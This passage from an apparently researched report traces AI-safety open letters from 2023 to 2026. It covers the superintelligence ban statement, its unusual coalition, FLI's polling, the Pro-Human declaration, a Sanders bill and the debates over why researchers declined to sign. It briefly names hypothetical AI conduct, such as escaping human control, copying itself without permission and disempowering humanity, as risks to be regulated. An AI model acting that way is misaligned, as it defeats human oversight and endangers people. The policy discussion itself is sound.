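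Phil D. Hall is the least certain case. The early pause list and the BCS list both describe a man of that name as a company founder and a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts, so he is probably the same person. He may have changed his mind between March and July, but he could also have agreed with both letters. FLI did not mention extinction in the pause letter, and a signer could regard a pause as one of the "critical decisions" that would make AI a force for good. The BCS letter is much harder to reconcile with the extinction statement, because BCS denied the danger that the Center for AI Safety wanted governments to reduce.

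Krishna Gade, the founder of Fiddler AI, signed both the pause letter and Mozilla's statement. He had worked on explainable AI at Facebook, and many signers of the pause letter worried that developers could not explain their own models. Someone with that worry could want both a halt to training and more access for outside researchers. Schneier's two signatures are weaker evidence that fear of extinction and support for open models go together, because he had disowned the word "extinction" long before he signed Mozilla's statement.

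The best example of someone who signed both statements is Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The two texts don't conflict. The Center for AI Safety's earlier statement ranked a danger but proposed no remedy. Mozilla's proposed openness as a remedy for "current and future harms" and didn't say which harms were most serious.

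## The October 2025 superintelligence statement and its alliance of left and right

Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025. So did evangelical leaders, a retired admiral, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and many of the scientists who had signed the 2023 warnings. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, called the signatories the "broadest group" ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A talk-show host's signature is weak evidence of whether superintelligence is dangerous, but it shows who is willing to campaign against it.

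### The names on the list

Scientists still headed the list. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in Beijing. Hardin, who wrote the launch press release for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), counted five Nobel laureates and identified four: the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Beatrice Fihn, who had led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 peace prize. That prize went to the campaign rather than to Fihn herself. The fifth was presumably Hinton, who had won the 2024 physics prize for his work on neural networks and was the only one of the five to win for work on AI. By the end of the month, FLI counted eight laureates.

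The best-known signatories from the American right were Bannon, who hosts the *War Room* podcast, and Glenn Beck, who founded Blaze Media. They did not speak for the Trump administration. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" a week before the launch.

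The religious signatories included Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers; Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, took Moore's signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. The signature is evidence of Moore's own views, but a few leaders' signatures don't show what millions of churchgoers think.

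Besides Rice, signatories with national security backgrounds included Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, and Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed, and FLI's October newsletter mentioned seven former members of Congress from both parties. Nearly all the officials FLI publicised had left office, so they could sign without embarrassing a government.

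The founders included Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, and the entertainers included Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am and Kate Bush.

Few of these groups had been prominent in 2023. A former presidential candidate signed the pause letter and a congressman later signed the extinction statement, but neither campaign relied on broadcasters or clergy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement but did not sign this one. Elon Musk, the most famous signer of the pause letter, was also missing at the launch, as Dupré noted in *Steves Unite*. Researchers at those three companies and at Meta did sign, according to the Future of Life Institute, and so did Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the most striking names shifted from people who were building the technology to mostly people with large audiences and no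 part in building it.

### How many people signed

On 22 October 2025, The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories, while Fortune (2025) reported over 1,000. Both were probably counting people FLI had signed up before the launch. By that evening, the form was open to the public and FLI was advertising more than 15,000 signatures.

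The Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put the figure for the end of October at "almost 65,000" in the text of its newsletter and "over" 65,000 in the headline. In July 2026 the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, of which FLI said 5,000 came from the parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. About nine-tenths of that total had therefore arrived in the first ten days.

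However, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also has a list of its open letters, which shows the number 134,015 between the superintelligence statement and the entry before it. *FLI Open Letters*, an older version of the list, puts each total above its own letter, so 134,015 must be the total for the superintelligence statement. FLI gives no date for it. The difference between this total and "more than 71,000" could come from a surge in signatures after July 2026 or from a different way of counting, such as including signatures FLI has not checked. The lower figure is safer to use.

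Either total is more than twice the pause letter's. But FLI had a larger mailing list and more famous supporters by then, so the growth doesn't measure how far public opinion had moved.

### Fears in the signatories' own words

In the launch release, Hardin included comments from eleven signatories besides FLI's own leaders. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Mullen, Benanti and Acemoglu were not among them, so the release did not explain why the most politically surprising signatories had signed. Acemoglu is known for his work on how automation affects workers, which may be why he signed, but this is a guess. The eleven who commented raised the following fears.

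| Fear | Who raised it in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Losing control of the machines | Fry expected "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Moore, Kim and Wolfsthal also spoke of control. |
| Loss of dignity or of humanity's place | Robinson thought superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity". Prince Harry wanted AI to serve humanity, not replace it. |
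| Moral wrong | Moore called creating it "immoral". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote of "human hubris". |
| Commercial exploitation | Gordon-Levitt accused big technology companies of wanting AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. |
| Extinction | Russell cited the developers' own estimates of the danger. Beall cited researchers' warnings. |
| Danger to one's own country | Nobody. Wolfsthal, the former security official, called it a challenge for all of humanity. |
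| Job losses | Nobody. |

The last two rows are surprising because FLI put economic obsolescence first in the statement's introduction and also listed national security. FLI may have chosen comments on other subjects. Both fears became much more prominent in 2026, when Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke for the cause.

The fear that the groups most clearly shared was loss of control. An evangelical leader, an actor and an arms control expert all described machines that people could not restrain, and Bengio wanted scientists to find a way to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The same fear motivated much of the technical research on AI safety, so on this point the new allies had joined a cause that scientists already had.

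The signatories made the same demand for different reasons. If researchers learned to build a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner, that would answer Bengio's main technical objection. He spoke of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he could accept it one day. Gordon-Levitt would have more reason to object, since a company that wanted to keep children looking at a screen could use a far more capable machine to do it. Moore considered superintelligence immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous, so proof that it was safe would remove only one of his objections.

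The historian Yuval Noah Harari also called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". He, Moore and Gordon-Levitt all contrasted it with useful "AI tools", a phrase FLI used in the statement's introduction. They may have taken the phrase from the text they were signing or from FLI's staff, so some of the agreement among people of such different backgrounds may come from FLI.

### How the wording made room for them

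FLI began the introduction by saying that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". A signer could therefore want AI to cure diseases, run a business or strengthen the army and still support the prohibition. Moore wanted such tools developed "rapidly". The pause letter, by contrast, would have stopped work on the successors to a product that millions of people were already using. The 2025 statement targeted superintelligence, which nobody had yet built, and few people outside the AI companies would lose anything by opposing it.

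The second condition, "strong public buy-in", mattered most to people whose objections were not technical. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, which would meet the first condition, an evangelical who thought it immoral or an actor who distrusted its owners could still try to persuade the public to refuse it. Anthony Aguirre, who ran FLI, said that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK". That complaint appeals to right-wing populists as much as to progressives, since both can direct it at billionaires.

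FLI also called for a prohibition "not lifted before" its conditions were met. This wording could accommodate both people who wanted superintelligence later, apparently including Bengio, and people who never wanted it, apparently including Moore. They would disagree only if the conditions were met.

FLI's omissions were just as useful. The statement did not mention China, a treaty, taxes on AI companies or who would enforce the ban. Someone who distrusted international bodies could imagine the US government enforcing it, while someone like Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, could imagine a global agreement. Critics such as Dean Ball thought these questions too important to leave open, but FLI would probably have lost one wing of the alliance by answering any of them.

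### The poll

FLI published a poll of American adults alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current path of unregulated development.

The 64 per cent combined the 30 per cent who, Transformer reported, thought superhuman AI should never be developed with the 34 per cent who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be made safe and controlled. The statement joined the same two groups. The press release described the safety test as "scientific agreement", while Fortune's report and the Future of Life Institute findings quoted on a forum described it as proof of safety. Proof is a much harder standard, and a technology might never meet it.

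FLI's president, Max Tegmark, drew the stronger conclusion that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent who liked the status quo from 100, which would count anyone without an opinion as an opponent. Transformer reported a more useful breakdown, in which a majority also called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop such AI, so these fears extended beyond specialists. But people who agree with a pollster about a danger may never vote on it, and a group campaigning for a ban had commissioned this poll.

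### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. They included union representatives, conservative academics, progressives who had recruited Sanders to run for president, and pro-Trump commentators. Nobody knew who else had been invited until they walked in, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge article that the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, carried on its website.

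The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI released on 4 March. It contains 33 principles under five headings: human control of AI, concentrated power, threats to childhood, family and other parts of human life, personal freedom, and accountability for AI companies. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34, perhaps because an item was split or merged. The declaration repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence, but most of the principles concern AI that already exists or soon could. FLI highlighted three in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026): no legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives whose AI causes certain egregious harms.

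The signers of the pause letter had received a finished text, but according to Hardin, the declaration took shape over several workshops before the coalition ratified it in New Orleans. It looks like a negotiated text, since the heading on concentrated power would suit a union or a consumer group, and the ban on AI personhood would suit a religious conservative who believes that only people have souls. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said that AI should serve "the good of the family" and "the good of the American worker". In the same release, Aguirre accused AI companies of harming children and being poised to eliminate jobs, neither of which he had mentioned in his October comment.

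Organisations could now join as well as individuals. The statement's website displays the logos of 42, including the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, the teachers' union AFT and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The 42 also include the long-established watchdogs Public Citizen and Common Cause, and AI safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. Few are conservative. The right's support came mainly from individuals, including Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim, and a broadcaster can leave an alliance more easily than a union that has consulted its members or officers.

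Bengio, Russell, Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also endorsed the declaration. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, was a more unexpected supporter because she had co-founded the AI Now Institute, one of FLI's critics in 2023. The declaration contained far more that people worried about present harms could support than either of FLI's earlier texts.

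The declaration is also weaker evidence about superintelligence than the 2025 statement, which dealt with nothing else. A union that cared about the other 32 principles could sign the declaration and accept the one on superintelligence. The declaration's breadth shows how many groups wanted restraints on AI companies, but not how many would have joined a campaign about superintelligence alone.

FLI again commissioned polling. In February, 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements for the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). Eighty-three per cent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77 per cent that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Few people would choose the opposite of either statement, so the results are better evidence of which slogans were safe than of which laws voters would accept. FLI was meanwhile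 spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, including Iowa, Kentucky and Michigan.

### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

The alliance was still meeting on 15 September 2026, when FLI held a day-long "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with both Sanders and Bannon on the programme. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that the speakers and guests included clergy, Gordon-Levitt and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

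The event came at a good moment for the organisers because leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown days earlier. But Trump had replied that the warnings were exaggerated, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

Sanders feared that AI would eliminate "tens of millions of jobs". Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Both blamed the technology companies, but they gave opposite answers to Johnson's point about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI in both countries and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, beginning with American chips, before turning to rules at home. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C.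 summit*, took this as a sign of the "limits of the new political convergence".

The two plans are partly compatible. A government could withhold chips while negotiating, and China might have more reason to accept a pause if it were short of chips. But Bannon wanted to cut China off from every part of the AI industry, and it is hard to see how the two countries would then inspect each other's laboratories, as a treaty would probably require. The 2025 statement had avoided this disagreement by not mentioning China.

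They also disagreed about how to get the restrictions. Bannon thought Congress was too slow and told the audience that the restrictions would have to come through "executive action", which meant relying on a president who had just called the warnings exaggerated. Sanders turned to Congress, and on 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar, another progressive, presented a bill. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before such systems were deployed. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

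The bill was the closest anyone in the alliance had come to turning the statement into law, and it went further than the statement. FLI had proposed a prohibition that scientists and the public could one day lift. The bill would make the ban permanent, which would satisfy the signatories who never wanted superintelligence but not those, like Bengio, who seemed to want it done safely. The bill also covered any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it was not better than people at everything.

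Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but both its sponsors were from the left, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presented it as a progressive plan. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Congress that Republicans controlled. The alliance's right-wing members were supposed to help win Republican support, but sharing a stage with Bannon had not produced a Republican co-sponsor by the time the bill appeared.

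Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, had said in the spring that on no other issue were Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which quoted him, added that the new allies didn't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. The declaration is some evidence that they agree on more than what they oppose, since its backers also supported labels and liability for executives. On superintelligence itself, however, they largely agree only in their opposition. People can demand a ban for different reasons, but to enforce one they would have to agree on who inspects the companies and what to do about China, and Sanders and Bannon already disagreed about China.

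FLI has had more success across party lines with smaller measures, mostly at state level. In October 2025 it welcomed a law that Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, had signed to make chatbots respond better to users at risk of suicide. The following month, FLI's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) warned subscribers that Congress might stop states from making such laws. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Neither step required the governor to take a position on superintelligence.

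## Why people worried about AI declined the 2025 statement

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), says he personally invited the head of every American frontier AI company to sign the superintelligence statement, and none did. He reported this soon after the launch in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. If he is right, those who declined include Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter. Demis Hassabis had also signed the extinction statement, but Tegmark may not have counted him because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Tegmark did not report any reasons the company heads gave.

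Tegmark's explanation was that people who cared about AI safety had split into two camps. Camp A wanted to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members thought that capitalism, weak regulation or competition with China made superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B thought that nobody should race, because the result might be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Both camps had signed the extinction statement, and he wrote that a key goal of the 2025 statement was to make people aware of the difference between them. He also thought that Camp A tended to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wanted binding safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

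The companies' public positions were closer to FLI's than this suggests. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that "obviously, no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them. That resembles FLI's first condition but applies to releasing a system, not developing one. OpenAI also didn't say who would decide whether the system was under control, whereas FLI wanted broad agreement among scientists.

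A later LessWrong post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, made the same point about individuals. Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei had said he wished there were more time. The author suspected it was "awfully convenient" for them to believe that coordination was impossible. A commenter suggested less cynically that people dislike calling for things they think will never happen, and that a company head who called for a prohibition while continuing to race would look like a hypocrite. The commenter thought FLI should have written plainly that any commitment applied only if the whole world agreed to stop.

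### Objections under Tegmark's post

Several people who took the danger seriously explained in the discussion why they would not sign. One was Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on OpenAI's alignment team, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He wanted thoughtful regulation of AI but thought the statement was too vague to lead to good laws. He wrote that nobody had agreed on what superintelligence was or how developing it differed from developing AI in general.

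The second half of this objection is stronger. FLI's definition describes a finished system, but a ban on development has to apply before such a system exists. A company training a better programming model may unintentionally be taking a step towards superintelligence, and an inspector would have no obvious way to tell.

Barak also feared that a prohibition would drive the work into secrecy, which he called "terrible for safety". He thought AI would go well only if outsiders could see what companies and countries were doing. Secrecy is a more serious worry with governments than with companies, because a military programme could hide a large data centre more easily than a business with customers and investors could. But companies were already keeping secrets without a ban. OpenAI, for example, had not disclosed GPT-4's size.

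Another commenter, who had signed the extinction statement, would have signed the 2025 statement "happily" if FLI's first condition had been the only one, but objected to the second, strong public buy-in. After decades in California, where voters decide many laws directly, the commenter had become sceptical of making critical decisions by poll or referendum. The commenter listed good things that many people had once opposed, including the smallpox vaccine, seat belts and unleaded petrol, and thought the world would be much worse off if people had waited for public approval of each one.

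Someone replied that humanity could have a say without a direct vote, and FLI had not specified how to measure buy-in. The examples of seat belts and vaccines also help FLI's case, because people accepted both after seeing them work and could have changed their minds if they disliked the results. If the signatories were right about superintelligence, a mistake might be impossible to reverse. Still, the buy-in condition that helped FLI include evangelicals and actors also put off at least one person who agreed with FLI about safety.

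A third objector held a position between Tegmark's two and was annoyed that he and others did not seem to understand it. This commenter wrote that people should try hard for global coordination but also invest in safety in case coordination failed, and that "a relatively responsible developer shouldn't unilaterally stop". If the most careful company stopped alone, its rivals would carry on and its safety work on its most advanced models would end. The argument is reasonable, but FLI had not asked any company to stop alone, so it counts against signing only if a signer expects to face demands to stop first.

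Others doubted that any ban was achievable. A commenter who leaned towards Camp A complained that advocates of a ban, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, hoped to persuade the world by argument while Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening Taiwan, and that they left the details of a treaty to others. The commenter would have taken a ban more seriously if its advocates had modelled it on an actual agreement, such as the New START treaty on nuclear weapons or the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

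### Dean Ball on the power to enforce a ban

Dean Ball made the most influential case against the statement. He had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He later told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years, and he called AI-assisted bioweapons "a real threat model, obviously".

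Dean Ball set out his objection to a ban most fully in November 2025, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate hosted by Liron Shapira. He argued that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them in a confined setting. Under a ban, he said, only a specially authorised group could do this, and that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel". If countries failed to cooperate, the ban would not work.

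Ball most feared a tyranny in which the few people who controlled AI ran the state, a protected middle class lived off legal privileges, and a large underclass had little power over their own lives. He thought many kinds of regulation, including licensing, made this more likely. Other critics of the statement worried that a ban would slow down useful products, but Ball also worried about who would hold power afterwards.

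According to Mowshowitz, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied on X, defending vague statements of values as a way to create common knowledge that people care about a problem, after which they can work out specific plans. He also questioned whether a ban would need the kind of body Ball described, and asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing. Ball accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery, but said he didn't understand how existing research could continue under the statement's terms. To him, Alexander seemed to be describing a different policy from the one FLI had called for. They ended the exchange without settling which research a ban would allow.

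In the same reply, Ball wrote that he would have "remained silent" if FLI had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about proving safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement. He had assumed that FLI added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball, and concluded, "I guess they were wrong." Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet.

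Ball's remark makes some sense, because under a permanent ban nobody would need to do the authorised research, so there would be no privileged laboratory to fear. But somebody would still have to stop every country from building superintelligence, so even a permanent ban would need much of the enforcement power he distrusted. Ball and Kokotajlo did not resolve the matter on X. They met again in April 2026 for what Boeree (2026), in *Anti-Debate*, called an experimental format. Each had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own.

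Tegmark answered Ball with a comparison to child labour, saying that people rightly demanded a ban on it before anyone had written a legal definition of "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour were far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of superintelligence. He preferred practical, incremental work. Mowshowitz did not see why the difficulty mattered to the principle.

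A country can protect its own children from child labour even if its neighbours do not, but a single country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger everyone. Even if the principle behind the two bans is the same, a call to ban superintelligence may commit its supporters to worldwide enforcement, which a call to ban child labour does not. One commenter under Tegmark's post disagreed, pointing out that strong consensus had, without binding laws, halted some DNA experiments in 1975 and produced rules against contaminating other planets. Those are useful precedents for voluntary restraint, but nobody had a large financial incentive to contaminate other planets.

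When Ball and Tegmark debated in November, Tegmark hardly defended a ban on superintelligence as such. He said a law would not need to define superintelligence. Instead, companies would have to show independent experts that a system would not help terrorists make bioweapons or overthrow the government, just as drug companies have to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe enough. This is a good answer to Barak's objection about definitions, but Ball noticed that it was now a proposal for licensing.

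He replied that aviation regulators check a plane's parts against standards based on experience, rather than asking for proof that it will never crash, and that nobody yet had such standards for a technology as general as AI. He also thought the regulator would consider more than catastrophic risks. He would not worry much if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected all nine justices to vote no. But he thought a panel that included union representatives might block a beneficial model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that the signatories had many different concerns, and said he would happily start with a single requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the government.

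Tegmark argued that learning from mistakes had worked for cars but would not work for a technology where one mistake was too many. His example was the hydrogen bomb, which nobody may buy, however careful they promise to be. He had earlier cited thalidomide to show that regulators need not name every harm in advance. He said the drug, taken for morning sickness, had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact, the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, and most of the 10,000 or so children it harmed were born in other countries, which supports his argument better than his own version does.

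Ball conceded that suing a company is no remedy if everyone is dead, and that extreme risks are a classic case for rules made in advance. But he preferred to apply those rules elsewhere, for example by requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. He also said he might have accepted a statement that called for investigation, or for guarantees about how companies test their models.

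Ball put the chance that AI would take control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark thought that without regulation people were more than 90 per cent likely to lose control. Shapira thought their policies followed from these numbers. That is mostly right, since a one-in-ten-thousand risk would hardly justify the cartel that Ball feared. The numbers in turn depend on how powerful they expected superintelligence to be. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to a later essay by Ball, argued that he overestimated how capable a superintelligence would have to be to defeat people. It would only need to be sufficiently better than them, not able to do anything it liked.

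### People who wanted a ban and declined

Some safety researchers agreed with a 2025 statement supporting a ban on superintelligence but declined to sign it. Two campaigners had circulated the statement, which was separate from FLI's, privately among people who had done technical safety research, mostly outside the frontier companies. They based it on a comment by Lucius Bushnaq under the LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take public stance*, in which he supported "some form of global ban or pause" and called the current way of developing AI completely insane. The campaigners published the researchers' objections with their own answers.

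| Reason for declining | The campaigners' answer |
|---|---|
| The wording is ambiguous, or I would put it differently. | Nearly everyone prefers their own wording, and signers can publish their reservations separately. |
| It leaves out my main concern. | Adding it would lose people with other concerns. |
| It doesn't explain how a ban would end. | Governments can lift any ban once scientists and the public change their minds. |
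| I don't want to expose myself. | Sign on condition that a certain number of colleagues do. |
| Safety researchers have little political capital and should save it for a crisis. | A crisis helps only campaigners who have prepared people for it. |

The campaigners wanted signatures, so they had reason to choose objections they could answer, and they did not say how many people had raised each one. They conceded that researchers had a good reason not to sign if the text failed to capture their views. A commenter thought the campaigners had caused this problem by writing the statement before looking for signers. The commenter advised asking researchers what they would sign before drafting anything, since researchers care more about literal accuracy than campaigners do.

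Some evidence supports the worry about political capital. By October 2025 Mowshowitz regretted having welcomed the pause letter. He wrote that opponents had for years used it "as a club" against anyone who warned about advanced AI, by claiming that all such people had wanted a pause in 2023. He still signed the superintelligence statement, but a researcher with the same experience could reasonably have decided not to risk another backlash.

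Others declined because they thought a ban would fail. Someone who replied to Bushnaq thought that a ban might be nice in theory but was not "remotely politically tractable", and that governments would probably implement it badly. This person and a company executive who thought the danger was nonsense would both be missing from any list of people who wanted a ban.

### Fear of employers

Tegmark wrote that an employee of one of the top companies had told him he would sign the 2025 statement if he didn't fear for his career. The story is second-hand and anonymous, and Tegmark had an interest in suggesting that his list understated support. But he also invited such employees to email him a promise to sign if a given number of colleagues did, such as five or ten, so that nobody would have to sign alone. The offer suggests that he thought there were several of them.

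Barak encouraged any of his colleagues at OpenAI who agreed with the statement to sign it, and he did not believe that signing would harm their careers. As far as he knew, those who had signed a petition for SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI had opposed in 2024, had faced no hostility. Other commenters welcomed this but thought he was promising more than he could deliver. He could not speak for his colleagues or for OpenAI's future managers, and he agreed that some people might worry about what a later employer would think.

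Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed the superintelligence statement under his own name. He had already written on LessWrong that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad". His signature shows that an OpenAI employee could sign, but not that others were wrong to fear retaliation. Those who feared it most would not have signed, and a well-known researcher can usually find another job more easily than a junior one.

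Populist messaging, as well as fear, could keep employees from signing. The day after signing, one signer received an email from the organisers that read "Let's take our future back from Big Tech." The signer guessed that this kind of populism would put off undecided employees of large technology companies. FLI needed the slogan, or something like it, to build its alliance of left and right.

### Red lines instead of a ban

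Gao had also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, a month before FLI's statement. Other signatories included his OpenAI colleague Gabriel Wu, Daniel Ziegler and Fabien Roger of Anthropic, Abbas Mehrabian and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and Rif Saurous, a principal research scientist at Google. Krakovna had also signed the pause letter.

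The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, and to enforce them. The organisers suggested possible limits on uses, such as a ban on putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, and on behaviour, such as a ban on building systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

| | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Superintelligence statement |
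|---|---|---|
| What would be forbidden | Particular uses and dangerous behaviour | Developing AI above a certain level of ability |
| Who should act | Governments, by international agreement | Nobody named |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | None |
| Could a company keep building stronger models? | Yes, if they stayed within the limits | Yes, until the work counted as developing superintelligence |

An employee could support the red lines and still believe in an employer's stated goal of building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its statement that many leading AI companies had this goal, and called for a prohibition on building superintelligence. A red line against machines that copy themselves without permission would not prohibit that. The red lines were also closer to Tegmark's proposal, in his debate with Ball, that the law name the outcomes it forbids and leave superintelligence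 undefined.

Signing was still a serious step, because an enforceable international agreement would need inspectors with real power over companies. Someone who shared Ball's fears could therefore object to this call too. The signatories left governments to choose the limits, so people with different limits in mind could sign.

### Are there two camps?

The LessWrong user Raemon thought Tegmark had identified a real disagreement but described it in a harmful way, because asking people which side they are on encourages them to defend a side. Raemon did not object to pointing out a major policy disagreement, but worried that naming the groups would make them more real and leave less room for other views. A second commenter agreed and cited the United States, where belief in man-made climate change had become a mark of political identity and people doubted it more even as the evidence grew.

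Tegmark's defenders thought the two groups already existed and that politeness was hiding them. One wrote that the 2025 statement was right to break up a false alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it. The user TsviBT went further and compared Camp A to the statisticians who argued that smoking did not cause cancer. In TsviBT's view, people who call Camp A's position nuanced miss that Camp A is taking one side in a conflict.

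Nobody in the discussion had evidence that the labels had changed anyone's mind, and the climate comparison is only an analogy. But two small polls cast doubt on the labels themselves, because most voters were somewhere between stopping for good and racing ahead. About 30 LessWrong users voted on a list of policies, and the most popular was to pause AI now if the whole world did so. Almost nobody supported a unilateral pause, and there was strong opposition to never building human-level AI. Of the 39 people who voted on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users try to do good as effectively as possible, 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, 21 per cent wanted one after a particular event or threshold, and 31 per cent preferred other regulation. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. Both samples are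 tiny and self-selected, and neither represents the people who run companies or fund research.

The people who declined to sign do not fit neatly into Tegmark's camps either. An OpenAI employee, writing on LessWrong, called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought it very unlikely to kill or disempower people in the next few decades. The employee opposed a general pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, yet would "happily" support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Ball opposed both FLI's statement and the kind of monopoly that the winner of a race might gain. The commenter who objected to the statement's demand for public buy-in agreed with its demand about safety. Tegmark's Camp A would have to include all three, along with people who wanted to win the race.

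Some members of Camp B never want superintelligence, while others want to wait until it is safe. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo leads, proposed delaying it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thought that people could slow its development but not prevent it, although a belief in inevitability was supposed to be typical of Camp A. People also move between positions. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who had helped to fund research on the danger explained why they were signing after holding back from earlier appeals for a pause.

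Tegmark's division works best when applied to the policy question of whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence under present conditions. His signatories answered no, and the company leaders he invited would not say so on his terms. The division is less useful for describing people, because they also considered wording, enforcement, public opinion and their own careers when deciding whether to sign. Tegmark partly acknowledged this when he warned against guessing a person's camp from their employer. Barak and Amodei declined the 2025 statement but signed the pacing statement nine months later.

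## The 2026 employee statement: what company staff would sign after declining a ban

On 28 July 2026, nine months after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a ban on superintelligence, 1,134 people at AI companies signed the pacing statement. The number who signed is a rough test of why company staff had held back from signing in 2025. We would expect few signatures if they had opposed any slowing of AI, but many if they had objected only to a ban or to their own employer stopping while its rivals carried on.

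### What the signatories asked for

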